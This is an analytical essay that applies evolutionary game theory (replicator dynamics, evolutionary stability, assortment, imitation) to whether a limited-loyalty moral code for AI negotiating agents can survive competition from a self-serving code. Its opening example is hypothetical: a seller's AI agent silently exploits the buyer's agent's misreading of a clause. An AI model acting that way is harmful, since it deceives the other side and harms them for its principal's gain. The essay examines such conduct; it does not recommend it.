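# Can an impartial moral code survive competition from more partial codes?

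## What it means for one moral code to invade another

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviors spread or die out in a population when the success of each depends on what everyone else does. Biologists developed it to explain contests between animals, and economists and philosophers have since applied it to social norms, including moral ones. It bears on the old idea in ethics that the right rules are those that would be best for everyone if nearly everyone accepted them. People who keep such rules may do worse than people who break them, and if others copy whoever does well, the rules will lose followers and may vanish.

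Suppose one company wants to buy a year's supply of packaging from another, and each has an AI agent negotiate for it. Each agent conceals its client's limit price and pushes for good terms. Early on, the seller's agent leaves a digit out of a price quote. Holding the seller to the mistake would save the buyer some money but might ruin the seller, so the buyer's agent points it out and goes back to bargaining. Later, the buyer's agent misreads a clause on late delivery. The misreading benefits the seller a little but could make the buyer lose its busiest month of business. The seller's agent keeps quiet and closes the deal.

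The two agents follow different codes. A code is a set of rules for how an agent deals with others and with its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The buyer's agent follows a limited-loyalty code, or L. Followers of L favour their principals, but only within limits that are best for everyone if all agents keep them. The other agent follows a self-serving code, or S. Followers of S take gains for their principals even when others lose more.

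After the deal, the seller has better results to show. Companies that compare results will tend to prefer an agent like the seller's, and developers will notice which agents customers choose. When a rare code spreads like this through a population where nearly everyone follows another code, game theorists say it invades.

### Why an impartial theory leaves room for loyalty

Being impartial here means giving equal weight to benefits of the same size, whoever receives them. An agent that bargains for its client seems to do the opposite.

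In a 1988 article on duties to fellow countrymen, the political theorist Robert Goodin offered a way to reconcile impartial morality with special duties, which he treats as general duties that a community has shared out. Everyone on a crowded beach has a duty to help a drowning swimmer, but they would get in each other's way if they all plunged in, so the community appoints a lifeguard and the duty falls on her. Hospital patients do better when each has their own doctor than when every doctor divides the day among all of them. Assigning duties sometimes helps because people can specialise, and sometimes because one person can keep only so many cases in mind. It can also be necessary for a procedure to work, as in an adversarial trial, where each side needs an advocate.

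On this account, a special duty gets all its moral force from the general duty behind it, so general considerations can override it, at least at the margins or in exceptional circumstances. Goodin adds that states may press the claims of their own citizens only on the presumption that everybody has a protector somewhere, and that it is wrong to press those claims hard against people who have none. He was writing about states, but the reasoning also applies to the packaging deal. The seller's agent may bargain hard because the buyer has an agent too, but it has much less excuse for exploiting a clause on which the buyer's agent has plainly failed to protect its client.

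A different argument for partiality starts from human psychology. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, the philosopher Brad Hooker suggests that people may be unable to care about strangers as much as they care about family and friends. If so, people might become completely impartial only by caring less about those close to them, and a world where everyone cares strongly about a few people could be better than one where everyone cares weakly about all. It is unclear whether this argument applies to software. Goodin's argument depends less on human feeling, so it fits AI agents better.

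Either way, an impartial theorist can want every client to have a loyal agent. What separates L from S is where the loyalty stops.

Rule consequentialism is the moral theory that most naturally yields a code like L. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) favours a version on which an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code whose acceptance by the overwhelming majority of each new generation would have the greatest expected value. Hooker speaks of internalization, meaning acceptance that shapes motives as well as conduct, because holding a rule can have good and bad effects apart from the acts it leads to. Rule consequentialists picture one code for nearly everyone because they think that, ideally, everyone would accept the moral rules. They stop short of 100 per cent because if everybody kept the rules, nobody would need rules about punishment, and since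 every rule takes effort to teach, the best code would leave those rules out. The entry describes 90 per cent as a defensible figure, though somewhat arbitrary, as any exact number would be.

The 90 per cent figure is a stipulation. The philosopher Holly Smith pointed out in 2010 that the value of a code held by 90 per cent depends on what the other 10 per cent accept. A minority in constant conflict with the rest causes much more trouble than one with nearly the same rules. Smith was discussing how to rank codes. A further question is whether the 10 per cent will stay at 10 per cent if its members are visibly doing better than their neighbours.

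### Evolutionary stability

John Maynard Smith and George Price provided the standard tool for that question in 1973, while trying to explain why animals seldom use their most dangerous weapons on members of their own species. Many biologists had answered that doing so would harm the species. Maynard Smith (1974) recounts in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* that he and Price wanted an explanation in which selection acts only on individuals and the success of one way of fighting depends on how the others fight.

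Write E(X, Y) for the average payoff to a follower of code X who meets a follower of code Y. The payoff is whatever measure of success decides which codes spread. L is evolutionarily stable against a rival S if one of two conditions holds:

(1) E(L, L) > E(S, L)

(2) E(L, L) = E(S, L) and E(L, S) > E(S, S)

L is evolutionarily stable against S if L does better against L than S does, or if the two do equally well against L and L does better against S than S does. To be called evolutionarily stable without qualification, L must pass this test against every code in a stated set of rivals.

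The conditions come from a short calculation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* sets out. Let a small share p of the population follow S while the rest follow L, and let everyone meet at random. Then the average payoffs are:

L: (1 − p) E(L, L) + p E(L, S)

S: (1 − p) E(S, L) + p E(S, S)

When p is close to zero, nearly every meeting is with a follower of L, so the first terms determine the result of the comparison unless they are equal, in which case the rare meetings with S matter.

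Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement than evolutionary stability. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by switching alone. For a population in which everyone follows L, this means that E(S, L) is no greater than E(L, L) for any rival S, so ties are allowed. Suppose followers of L deal fairly with each other and refuse to deal again with anyone who cheats them, while followers of a gentler code deal fairly with everybody and never refuse. As long as nobody cheats, the two codes lead to the same conduct and payoffs. No one gains by switching, so universal L is a Nash equilibrium. But it fails condition (2) when the gentler code is among the rivals, so it is not evolutionarily stable. The gentler code can become more common by chance until cheats can find plenty of people who will tolerate them.

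A Nash equilibrium or an evolutionarily stable outcome need not be the best one for the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium and the only evolutionarily stable outcome, yet both players would be better off if both cooperated.

In Maynard Smith's own, starker example, two animals want a prize worth v, and the one willing to wait longer gets it. Both lose one unit of payoff for each unit of time they wait. No fixed waiting time is stable, because a rival that waits slightly longer does better. The stable strategy is to wait for a random time drawn from an exponential distribution with mean v. Its average payoff is zero, because the two animals' combined losses from waiting equal the value of the prize on average. The group would do best if every contest ended after a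 very short random wait.

### From breeding to copying

Nothing in the two conditions mentions genes. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, allowed for two mechanisms when they turned the static definition into a theory of change: individuals may have offspring who behave as they do, or they may switch to whatever is doing well. Their equation, which later writers named the replicator equation, is

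dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that follows code i, and dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which that share changes. The average payoff to followers of code i, given the present mix of codes, is fᵢ, and the average payoff across the population is f̄. A code with an above-average payoff gains followers, and its share grows at a proportional rate equal to fᵢ − f̄. This form assumes a very large population whose members meet at random (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003, *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*).

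With only L and S in play, and x for the share that follows S, the equation becomes

dx/dt = x (1 − x)(f_S − f_L)

The factor x(1 − x) reflects how often followers of the two codes meet. For a given gap in payoffs, change is slow when either code is rare and fastest when the population is evenly split.

Apart from the case where the payoffs are always equal, Hofbauer and Sigmund list three possible outcomes. One code may drive out the other from any starting mix, or the two may coexist stably. In the third outcome, each code resists invasion once it is common, and the two are separated by a threshold that Hofbauer and Sigmund call an invasion barrier. This threshold matters for AI agents because evolutionary stability protects L only against a rival that starts out rare. A large developer that moved all its agents to S in one update could put S past the threshold from the start.

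When members of a population copy those who earn more, a process called imitation dynamics, their strategies can spread according to the same equation that describes breeding, the replicator equation. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives a short proof, which he admits is not rigorous. In his model, two members chosen at random compare their latest payoffs. If the first has earned less, it adopts the second's strategy with a probability proportional to the gap; otherwise it keeps its own. As the population grows without limit, the shares of the two strategies come to obey the replicator equation, up to a change in the unit of time.

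This proof requires the chance of copying to be proportional to the payoff gap. Fontanari shows that the replicator equation no longer follows if that chance is a non-linear function of the gap. Suppose that companies look only at which agent came out ahead last quarter and ignore the margin. A code that wins slightly in most quarters and loses a fortune in a few could then spread even though its average payoff is lower. In the same way, S might look better to a customer who has not yet seen the lawsuit.

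### What a claim of stability depends on

Whether L is stable depends on which codes can compete with it. Maynard Smith's waiting contest shows how much the choice of competitors matters. He supposes that both animals can tell which of them arrived first, and considers a strategy in which the first is prepared to wait longer than the prize is worth and the second leaves at once. Each animal now earns v/2 on average instead of nothing, and the strategy is stable against every rival that ignores the order of arrival. The opposite convention, under which the second to arrive always wins, is just as stable, and whichever is established first will persist.

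The old random wait is no longer safe from invasion. A follower of the convention earns zero against animals that use the random wait, just as they do against each other, but does better than they do against another follower of the convention, so condition (2) fails. The random wait looked unbeatable until someone thought of another strategy, and the designers of AI agents can think of many.

Both the derivation above and the replicator equation assume that players meet at random, and the results can change without that assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Nowak and May in which players on a grid play the prisoner's dilemma only with their neighbours. Two cooperators get 1.1 each, two defectors get 0.1 each, and a cooperator who meets a defector gets nothing. When a defector gets 2.8 against a cooperator, defection takes over the grid, as the replicator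 equation predicts. When a defector gets 1.2 against a cooperator, cooperators and defectors coexist, though defection is still the only evolutionarily stable strategy by the standard definition. Assortment is the degree, on a scale from 0 to 1, to which followers of a code meet one another more often than they would by chance. Companies choose their trading partners, so there is little reason to expect an assortment of exactly zero among their agents.

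Whether one code invades another also depends on what counts as success. For animals, Maynard Smith could use reproductive success, which puts food, injury and lost time on a single scale. He thought the lack of such a scale was a major difficulty in applying game theory to people. For AI agents, the payoff might be the value of contracts closed in a quarter, or the rate at which customers renew. Neither is the well-being that rule consequentialists use to rank codes, so a code can come first on one scale and last on the other. The choice of payoff measure can also reverse the result even if no one behaves differently. S looks good if customers judge agents by the terms of a single deal, but it may not if they also count the suppliers who will not deal with them again.

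Two questions remain about L. The first is whether it can resist invasion by S under plausible assumptions about rival codes, who meets whom and how success is measured. The second is whether, if it can't, that is a reason to think L is the wrong moral code, or only a reason to expect that people and their agents will fail to keep it.

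## Payoff models: a limited-loyalty code against a self-serving rival

Whether L can resist S depends on how much S's followers gain and who bears the losses. We can work this out exactly in a small example, using illustrative numbers rather than measured ones.

Suppose that when two followers of L close a deal, each principal gains 10. A follower of S always finds a way to take another 3 for its own principal, which reduces the other principal's gain by 5, as the seller's agent did when it kept quiet about the late-delivery clause. So when a follower of S meets a follower of L, S's principal gains 13 and L's gains 5. When two followers of S meet, each principal gains the extra 3 but loses 5, which leaves both with 8.

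| | Against L | Against S |
|---|---|---|
| A follower of L earns | 10 | 5 |
| A follower of S earns | 13 | 8 |

For simplicity, let the payoff be both what the principal gets from the deal and what other companies use to decide which agent to copy. The average payoff then also measures how well the whole population does. By that measure L is the better code, since everyone gets 10 when everyone follows L and 8 when everyone follows S.

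### Why S spreads

L fails the first stability condition, because a lone follower of S earns 13 among followers of L, who earn 10 from each other. The second condition applies only to ties, so L is not stable. S meets the first condition, because followers of S earn 8 from each other, while a lone follower of L among them earns 5. The example is a prisoner's dilemma in which following S is defection.

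Let p now be the share of the population that follows L. With random meetings, the average payoffs are:

L: 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p

S: 13p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 5p

S earns 3 more than L at every mix of the two codes. Followers of both codes meet followers of S equally often and lose 5 each time, but only followers of S gain the extra 3. The population's average payoff is 8 + 2p, so it falls steadily as L loses followers.

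With a constant gap of 3, the replicator equation becomes dp/dt = −3p(1 − p). The ratio of S followers to L followers grows by a factor of e³, or about 20, in one unit of time. L falls from 90% to 10% of the population in about 1.5 units, as that ratio rises 81-fold from 1:9 to 9:1. The real length of a unit depends on how often companies compare agents and how readily they switch.

Over that period the average payoff drops from 9.8 to 8.2, and the payoff to followers of S drops from 12.5 to 8.5. Once L's share is below 40%, even followers of S earn less than the 10 that everyone earned under universal L. But no company gains by switching back to L alone, since that would lower its payoff by 3 at any point.

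These figures assume an assortment of zero. With more, as in models of correlated encounters, the lead of S would shrink.

### If S costs its followers trust

S's payoff of 13 against L in the table also depends on followers of L dealing with S as openly as they deal with each other. Suppose instead that they share less information with agents that have a bad reputation and ask them for more guarantees, and that this lowers the payoff to a follower of S by 4 in every such deal. S then earns 9 against L, and the other three payoffs are unchanged.

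Both codes are now evolutionarily stable, because L earns 10 against L while S earns 9, and S earns 8 against S while L earns 5. The average payoff to S is now 8 + p, while L still gets 5 + 5p, so L is ahead only if its share p is above 0.75. Above that share L grows until everyone follows it, and below it L dies out. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, give a general formula for the threshold in coordination games like this one. Here the formula gives (8 − 5) / (10 − 5 − 9 + 8) = 0.75.

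The threshold is so high because only followers of L impose the penalty. If distrust lowers an S follower's payoff by k in each deal with a follower of L, the average loss per deal is kp, where p is L's share. L is ahead only when kp is more than 3, so the threshold is 3/k. A penalty of 6 would lower it to 50%. With a penalty below 3, L is behind at every share.

S therefore takes over from a larger set of starting points than L does, and Traulsen and Hauert call a strategy with this property risk dominant. An agent that thought its next counterpart equally likely to follow either code would expect a payoff of 8.5 from following S and 7.5 from following L.

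Bringing L back would also look like a mistake for some time. Two followers of S earn 16 between them, but a follower of S and a follower of L earn only 14, because distrust destroys some of the value of the deal. As companies in a population of S return to L, the average payoff falls from 8 to a low of 7.75 when a quarter have switched. It doesn't get back to 8 until half follow L, and at that point L is still losing followers.

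The outcome also depends on how followers of S fare against one another. They might end up in court with each other so often that each earns only 4. The table below combines the two changes, with L still earning 10 against L and 5 against S.

| S earns against L | S earns against S | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8 | S drives out L |
| 9 | 8 | Each code is stable; L grows only above 75% |
| 13 | 4 | The mix settles at 25% L and 75% S |
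| 9 | 4 | L drives out S |

In the last row everybody distrusts S, including its own followers, and L wins from any starting point. So a general reputation for unscrupulous dealing among S's followers helps L much more than distrust from L's followers alone. Such a reputation also requires that others can tell which agents follow S.

### One large developer among several

The analysis so far has assumed that each company chooses its own agent, but in practice a few developers may supply agents to nearly everyone. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that models of this kind usually treat artificial agents as independent, although agents that belong to one company may coordinate.

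Go back to the first payoff table, without the penalty for distrust. Suppose that every developer's agents follow L, and that users deal with one another at random, whoever made their agents. A developer with a share m of all users then moves all its agents to S in one update. Its users now meet each other in a fraction m of their deals, which pay them 8, and meet followers of L in the rest, which pay them 13. Their average is

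8m + 13(1 − m) = 13 − 5m

The developer's own users got 10 before the switch, so it makes them worse off if m is more than 0.6. Each of them gains 3 per deal, but those same users bear a share m of the 5 that the other side loses per deal. The net effect, 3 − 5m, is the same whatever the other developers do. A developer that cares only about its own users' results, and judges them correctly, will choose S if it has less than 60% of the market and L if it has more.

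If a developer with a 70% share switches to S, its users get 9.5 instead of 10, and its rivals' users, who now meet S in 70% of their deals, get 6.5. The switch hurts the developer's own customers, but anyone who compares the products will find that its agent earns 3 more than the others.

Suppose two rivals of equal size share the other 30%. If one of them copies the leader, its users' payoff rises from 6.5 to 8.75. The payoff for the leader's users drops to 8.75 as well, and the payoff for users of the last developer still following L drops to 5.75. When that developer copies too, everyone gets 8. Each rival was right to copy, given what the others had already done, but every user ends up with 2 less than at the start.

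Even a developer with a 70% share could switch to S because of an ordinary product test. If it tries S on 1% of its users, those users earn almost 13 while the rest still earn about 10, an apparent gain of 3. But the full release brings a loss of 0.5, because most of the people harmed in the test were the developer's own customers outside the trial group.

If a leader stays with L while smaller rivals with 30% of the market choose S, the leader's users get 8.5 and the rivals' users get 11.5. Switching to S would close the gap, but the leader's own users would then get only 8. A developer that maximises its users' payoff would therefore stay with L, while one that copies whoever is ahead would switch.

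### Stability in a small population

The stability conditions in the previous section assume a population so large that one newcomer has almost no effect on everyone else's payoff. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extends the concept of evolutionary stability to finite populations, where that effect can be large.

Suppose one of N agents follows S, and each agent deals equally often with all the others. The agent following S never meets itself, so it never suffers the loss its conduct causes. Each of the others meets it in one of every N − 1 deals and loses 5 each time, so they average 10 − 5/(N − 1).

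In the version with distrust, S earns 9 against L, and L is evolutionarily stable in a large population. If one of seven agents follows S and the rest follow L, the followers of L average about 9.2, so the follower of S is behind. With six agents there is a tie. With five, the followers of L average 8.75, so the follower of S is ahead, even though it would have earned 10 by following L. Distrust does not protect L in a population this small.

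Schaffer calls behaviour like this "spiteful" because individuals playing a stable strategy in a finite population act to lower their competitors' payoffs as well as to raise their own. He found that spite increases as the population gets smaller.

The same thing happens with large developers. Suppose a developer with 30% of the market moves to S when distrust limits S to a payoff of 9 against L. Its users' average payoff falls from 10 to 8.7, because they now earn 9 from followers of L and 8 from each other. The average payoff of its rivals' users falls to 8.5. A developer maximising its users' payoff would not make this switch, but anyone comparing the two groups would conclude that it had worked.

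Schaffer's later paper, *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that competition doesn't generally weed out firms that fail to maximise profit when firms have market power, although economists have often assumed that it does. A firm that gives up some profit may still be more likely to survive than its profit-maximising competitors if it harms them more than it harms itself.

### Copying the most successful firm

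Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proved the best-known result about this kind of copying. In his model, a few identical firms sell the same good, and each chooses how much to produce. Now and then a firm copies the output of the firm that earned the most in the last period. Occasionally a firm makes a mistake and picks an output at random. If mistakes are rare, the firms spend nearly all their time in the long run at the competitive, or Walrasian, outcome, in which each produces as if it had no influence on the price.

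Two firms each have costs of 1 per unit, and the price is 13 minus their total output. If each makes 4 units, the price is 5 and each earns 16, which is the Nash equilibrium. If one firm raises its output to 6 by mistake, the price falls to 3, and that firm earns 12 while its rival earns 8. The mistake costs the firm 4 but costs the rival 8, so the rival copies the higher output. With both at 6, the price is 1 and neither makes a profit.

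Moderation doesn't spread in the same way. If one firm goes back to 4 units, the price rises to 3 and that firm earns 8 instead of nothing. But the other firm, still making 6 units, earns 12, so the firm that cut back sees this and returns to 6.

The two firms sell at the same price, so whenever the price is above cost, the one that sells more earns more. Raising output lowers the price for both firms, but this shared loss doesn't change which of them earns more. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper 2004) extends the theorem to a wider class of games with this feature. These include the use of a common resource, such as a fishery, and a bargaining game in which each player names a demand and everyone's chance of getting what they asked for falls as the total rises. Copiers in the bargaining game end up making the largest demand open to them, provided that it leaves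 some chance of success, because each player's demand lowers the odds for all of them equally.

One suitable mistake is enough to start the move to this outcome from any other state in which all players act alike, but one mistake is never enough to leave it. Schipper notes that convergence is therefore fairly quick compared with many similar results.

In Vega-Redondo's market, copying ruins the firms' profits but helps their customers, who get more of the product at a lower price. So the theorem implies that copying drives down the payoffs of those who copy each other, not that it is bad for society. In the L and S example the result is bad because the users on both sides of every deal receive all the payoffs, and no third party benefits.

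### Which assumptions do the work

S spreads among a few large developers because of two assumptions. Copiers judge success relative to their rivals, and the harm an agent does to outsiders doesn't reduce its success.

The result would change if agents had to pay for the harm they did. Suppose a follower of S must pay back some of the 5 it costs the other side. Its lead of 3 shrinks by the amount it pays, so any payment over 3 puts L ahead at every mix, even if it doesn't cover the whole loss.

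The effect of relative judgement depends on which rivals people compare. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, observe that spite cannot evolve under the standard replicator equation, but it evolved readily when they based selection on local outcomes rather than on the state of the whole population. With the penalty for distrust, a lone follower of S earns 9, which is less than the population average of about 10 but more than the 5 that the follower of L earns in the same deal. A company will therefore copy S if it compares the two parties to each deal, but not if it compares agents' earnings across the whole market.

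Copying the best performer is hard to displace as a strategy because it is hard to beat. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, studied two-player games in which one player copies the other whenever the other did better in the previous round. In a large class of these games, including every symmetric game with two strategies, the opponent's total lead can never exceed the largest possible payoff gap in a single round. In the first payoff table that gap is 8. A copier that starts with L against S loses the first round 13 to 5, switches to S, and draws every later round.

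Once both sides play S, each earns 8 a round instead of the 10 it would earn if both played L. This gives a patient opponent of a copier a reason to hold back. Playing S against a copier earns 13 in the first round and 8 in every later round. After three rounds the total is 29, compared with 30 for sticking to L, and the gap keeps growing. The copier won't return to L, because anyone who tries L against S earns less than S does. So a developer that knows its one big rival will copy it should keep to L if it cares about its own results over several rounds, but switch to S if it cares about its lead over the rival.

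Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025), in *Evolving Rules*, examine whether firms in a Vega-Redondo market keep copying when they can choose another rule for setting output. Firms can either copy the most profitable firm or produce the best response to what the others produced last time. When they reconsider their rule, they look at how each firm's rule has done on average since that firm adopted it.

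Suppose the two firms have been stuck at 6 units and no profit for ten quarters. One firm then changes to best response and cuts its output to 3. The price rises to 4, so the firm earns 9 and its rival earns 18. But over the eleven quarters the rival's rule has averaged only about 1.6 a quarter, while the new rule has averaged 9. The rival may therefore adopt the new rule too, in which case the two firms settle at 4 units and 16 each. Ding and colleagues conclude that when firms make mistakes about rules less often than about output, the market can end up either with all firms using best response and producing the Nash quantity, or with all firms copying and producing the competitive quantity.

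This helps L only a little. In the first payoff table, a developer with less than 60% of the market would still choose S if it stopped copying and worked out its best response. Choosing the best response protects L only when the developer is big enough to bear most of the harm, or when distrust or liability has already made S unprofitable.

Vega-Redondo's theorem also depends on its assumption that firms are identical. *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) showed that if firms' costs differ even slightly, every outcome in which they all act alike occurs some of the time in the long run, although the competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well in the paper's laboratory markets. Developers of AI agents certainly differ in their costs, so the theorem shouldn't be read as a forecast that they will all end up with S.

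### How strongly payoffs affect copying

So far, the companies notice who is doing better and act on it. Real comparisons are noisy. A company may keep its agent out of habit or because of a long contract, or switch to a worse one on a salesman's word. Intensity of selection measures how much differences in payoff affect who copies whom.

Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, model it with a single number, β. Two members of the population compare payoffs, and the chance that the first adopts the second's code is

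1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where d is how much more the second one earned. If β is zero, payoffs make no difference and the first member switches half the time. If β is very large, it always adopts the better code and never the worse one, however small the gap. In between, it sometimes makes the wrong choice.

The same authors derived the chance that a code which starts with a given number of followers will eventually take over a finite population. Their formula is simpler for games like the one in the first payoff table, where the gain from switching doesn't depend on the opponent's code. The table below applies their results to that example, with each member's payoff averaged over its deals. The middle column is for a large population and assumes each company compares its agent with one other company's about once a quarter.

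| β | Chance that L adopts S when the two compare | Quarters for L to fall from 90% to 10% | Chance that one S among 20 takes over | Chance that one L among 20 takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | no trend | 5% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 51% | about 290 | 7% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 57% | about 30 | 28% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 95% | about 5 | 96% | practically none |

At β = 0, a single newcomer among 20 agents has a one in 20 chance of taking over by luck, whatever code it follows. As β rises, the odds quickly turn against L. Depending on β, S could take anywhere from a little over a year to more than 70 years to replace L. At the slowest speed, the agents would have changed beyond recognition before S took over.

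β can be interpreted only relative to the units of payoff. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) points out that adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing in this model, while multiplying every payoff by some factor has the same effect as multiplying β by that factor. The baseline of 10 therefore does not affect how fast S spreads. If the sums at stake in each deal were ten times as large, S would spread as if companies were ten times as sensitive to payoffs.

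Weak selection helps L in the first payoff table because it slows the spread of S, which would otherwise win. It hurts L when L is protected by distrust. In that case, S begins to do better than L only after its followers reach 25% of the population. In a large population, a newly introduced S will almost never get that far under strong selection, but it can do so by luck when selection is weak.

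According to *Universality of weak selection* (2010), a newcomer in a coordination game has a better chance of taking over a large population under weak selection than luck alone would give it if the share it needs to reach is less than one third. S needs only a quarter, so it passes this test even though L is evolutionarily stable. S would fail only if the loss from being distrusted were more than 4.5 in each deal with a follower of L, rather than the 4 assumed above. Where L depends on companies avoiding agents with a bad reputation, it needs customers who closely track results across the whole market.

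## Models of how norms evolve: Skyrms and Binmore

Most of the calculations so far assume that companies meet at random and that the two sides of each deal have no history. Two theories of how moral norms arise each change one of these assumptions. In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms analyzes populations in which followers of a code meet each other more often than they would by chance. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, the economist Ken Binmore (2006) assumes that people expect to deal with each other again. Both think that norms can spread because people copy whoever does well, so neither assumes that a code will last because it is good for everyone.

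### When like meets like

If meetings are random, a company has the same chance of meeting a follower of L whatever code its own agent follows. Skyrms replaced that single chance with one that depends on the company's own code. As Skyrms (2002) states the rule, the average payoff to code B is

Σ pr(Aᵢ | B) E(B, Aᵢ)

pr(Aᵢ | B) is the chance that a follower of B meets a follower of code Aᵢ, and the sum runs over all the codes in the population. He borrowed the idea from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory of rational choice, in which people weigh each outcome of an act by its probability given that they perform the act.

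Let r be the assortment and p the share of the population that follows L. In Skyrms's version, a follower of L meets another follower of L with probability p + r(1 − p), and a follower of S meets a follower of L with probability (1 − r)p. If r is 0, both chances equal p and meetings are random. If r is 1, everyone meets only their own kind. With the payoffs from the first table in the previous section, the averages are:

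L: 5 + 5p + 5r(1 − p)

S: 8 + 5p(1 − r)

S therefore leads by 3 − 5r, whatever the mix of codes. L drives out S exactly when r is greater than 3/5, the gain from following S divided by the harm it does. A follower of S gains 3 in every deal, but its chance of meeting another follower of S is higher by r than that of a follower of L, and it loses 5 in each such meeting.

Again, a developer needed a 60% share of the market before S stopped benefiting its own users, because the harm has to fall on them often enough to cancel what they gain.

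The condition has the same form as a rule the biologist William Hamilton proposed in the 1960s for altruism between relatives. Helping a relative can evolve if the benefit, multiplied by the degree of relationship, exceeds what the helper gives up. Skyrms (2007) notes in *Evolution and the Social Contract* that a version of Hamilton's rule follows from correlation alone. Here, following L means giving up 3 to spare the other side a loss of 5. Full siblings have a degree of relationship of 1/2, which would not be enough to protect L.

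An assortment of 3/5 is high. If half of all companies used L, those companies would have to make four out of every five of their deals with each other.

Skyrms argues that every explanation of cooperation in a true prisoner's dilemma works through correlation. With random meetings in a large population, defectors must do better than cooperators, just as S did in the first payoff table. Theories based on kinship, neighbours or competition between groups all describe some mechanism that brings cooperators together. Skyrms adds that a given mechanism may produce too little correlation, so each needs checking.

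Smaller amounts of assortment help if L already has some other protection. In the version where followers of L distrust S, L grew only if more than 75% of companies followed it. With assortment r, it needs a share above (3 − 5r) / (4(1 − r)), which is 62.5% when r is 0.2 and about 42% when r is 0.4. Skyrms also points out that in games with two stable states, correlation can fade once cooperation is established, because a population of cooperators no longer needs it. Without distrust, L would start to decline again as soon as r fell below 3/5.

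Assortment can also be negative, meaning that followers of different codes meet more often than they would by chance. In the previous section's case where everybody distrusts S, including its own followers, S earns 1 less than L at every mix but still lowers the other side's payoff by 5. If followers of S seek out followers of L strongly enough to push r below −1/5, S still earns more than L. This is the spite that Schaffer found in small populations, and this kind of sorting can produce it in large ones too. Skyrms gives the example of a strain of *E. coli* that gives up some reproduction to make a poison harmless to itself. A few of these bacteria can't invade a well-stirred beaker, but a clump of them can take over a petri dish.

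### Dividing a cake

In Skyrms's best-known model, two people with equal claims to a cake each demand a share without knowing what the other will demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, each gets what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models* limits the possible demands to a third, a half and two thirds, which Skyrms labels modest, fair and greedy.

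| | Against modest | Against fair | Against greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest earns | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fair earns | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Greedy earns | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

A population in which everyone demands half can resist the other two demands without assortment. A greedy newcomer always asks for too much and gets nothing, and a modest one gets a third. Both do worse than those who demand half, so fair division is evolutionarily stable.

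But a population that is half greedy and half modest is also stable. The modest always get 1/3. The greedy get 2/3 when they meet the modest and nothing when they meet each other, so they also average 1/3. A newcomer who demands half succeeds only against the modest and averages 1/4. On average, a third of the cake goes to waste, but fair division does too poorly for others to copy it.

The state a population reaches depends on where it starts. *Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms 1999) reports simulations of a version in which people divide ten dimes, running the replicator equation from 100,000 randomly chosen starting mixes. In 62,209 runs, everyone ended up demanding five dimes. In 27,469, some people ended up demanding four and others six. Another 8,801 runs ended in a mix of three and seven, and the remaining 1,521 in even more unequal mixes. With coarser or finer divisions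 of the money, between 57% and 63% of starting points led to fair division.

Random experiments could in principle move a population out of an unequal state. If people occasionally try a demand at random, enough of them will eventually try fair division at the same time, and in the very long run the population will spend most of its time at fair division. But Alexander and Skyrms calculate that in a population of 10,000 stuck at demands of four and six, 1,334 people who demand six would have to switch to five simultaneously. They admit that an explanation that takes so long to work is less than compelling.

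Assortment works much faster. Skyrms found that with r = 1/5, every starting mix that includes some fair players leads to universal fair division. The rival state becomes unstable at a slightly lower value, r = 1/6. In that state, a rare fair player gets 1/2 from the other fair players it meets, who make up a share r of its partners, and averages r/2 + 1/4 overall, which exceeds 1/3 once r passes 1/6.

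L needed an assortment of 3/5, while fair division needs only about 1/6, because overreaching has different consequences in the two games. Anyone who demands too much of the cake loses the deal immediately, so fair division is already the best reply to itself, and assortment only has to remove its rival. The seller's agent in the packaging deal, by contrast, lost nothing by keeping quiet about the misread clause. The cake game is a good model for open bargaining over a price, where greed can wreck the deal, but it is less useful for modeling advantages that the other side doesn't notice.

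### Neighbours

Alexander and Skyrms also studied a population in which assortment arises on its own. They put 10,000 players on a square grid, and each divided ten dimes with its eight nearest neighbours. After each round, players copied their most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better than they had. Fair division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, and in all the exceptions fewer than 17 of the 10,000 players began by demanding half. It took about 16 rounds on average to spread, compared with 46 for the replicator equation to settle.

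To check whether the grid or the copying rule was responsible, they varied each separately, with 10,000 runs for each combination. With fixed neighbours, about 99.7% of runs ended in fair division under both copying rules. When players got a new random set of "neighbours" every round, 68% of runs did so under one rule and 70% under the other. So the higher rate comes from dealing with the same people nearby.

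They explain it by looking at the border of a patch of fair players. Fair players one row inside the border earn 5 from each of their eight neighbours, or 40 in total. A player across the border who demands 6 has at least three fair neighbours and gets nothing from them, so it can earn at most 30. The fair players at the border therefore copy the ones behind them, and the greedy players cannot advance.

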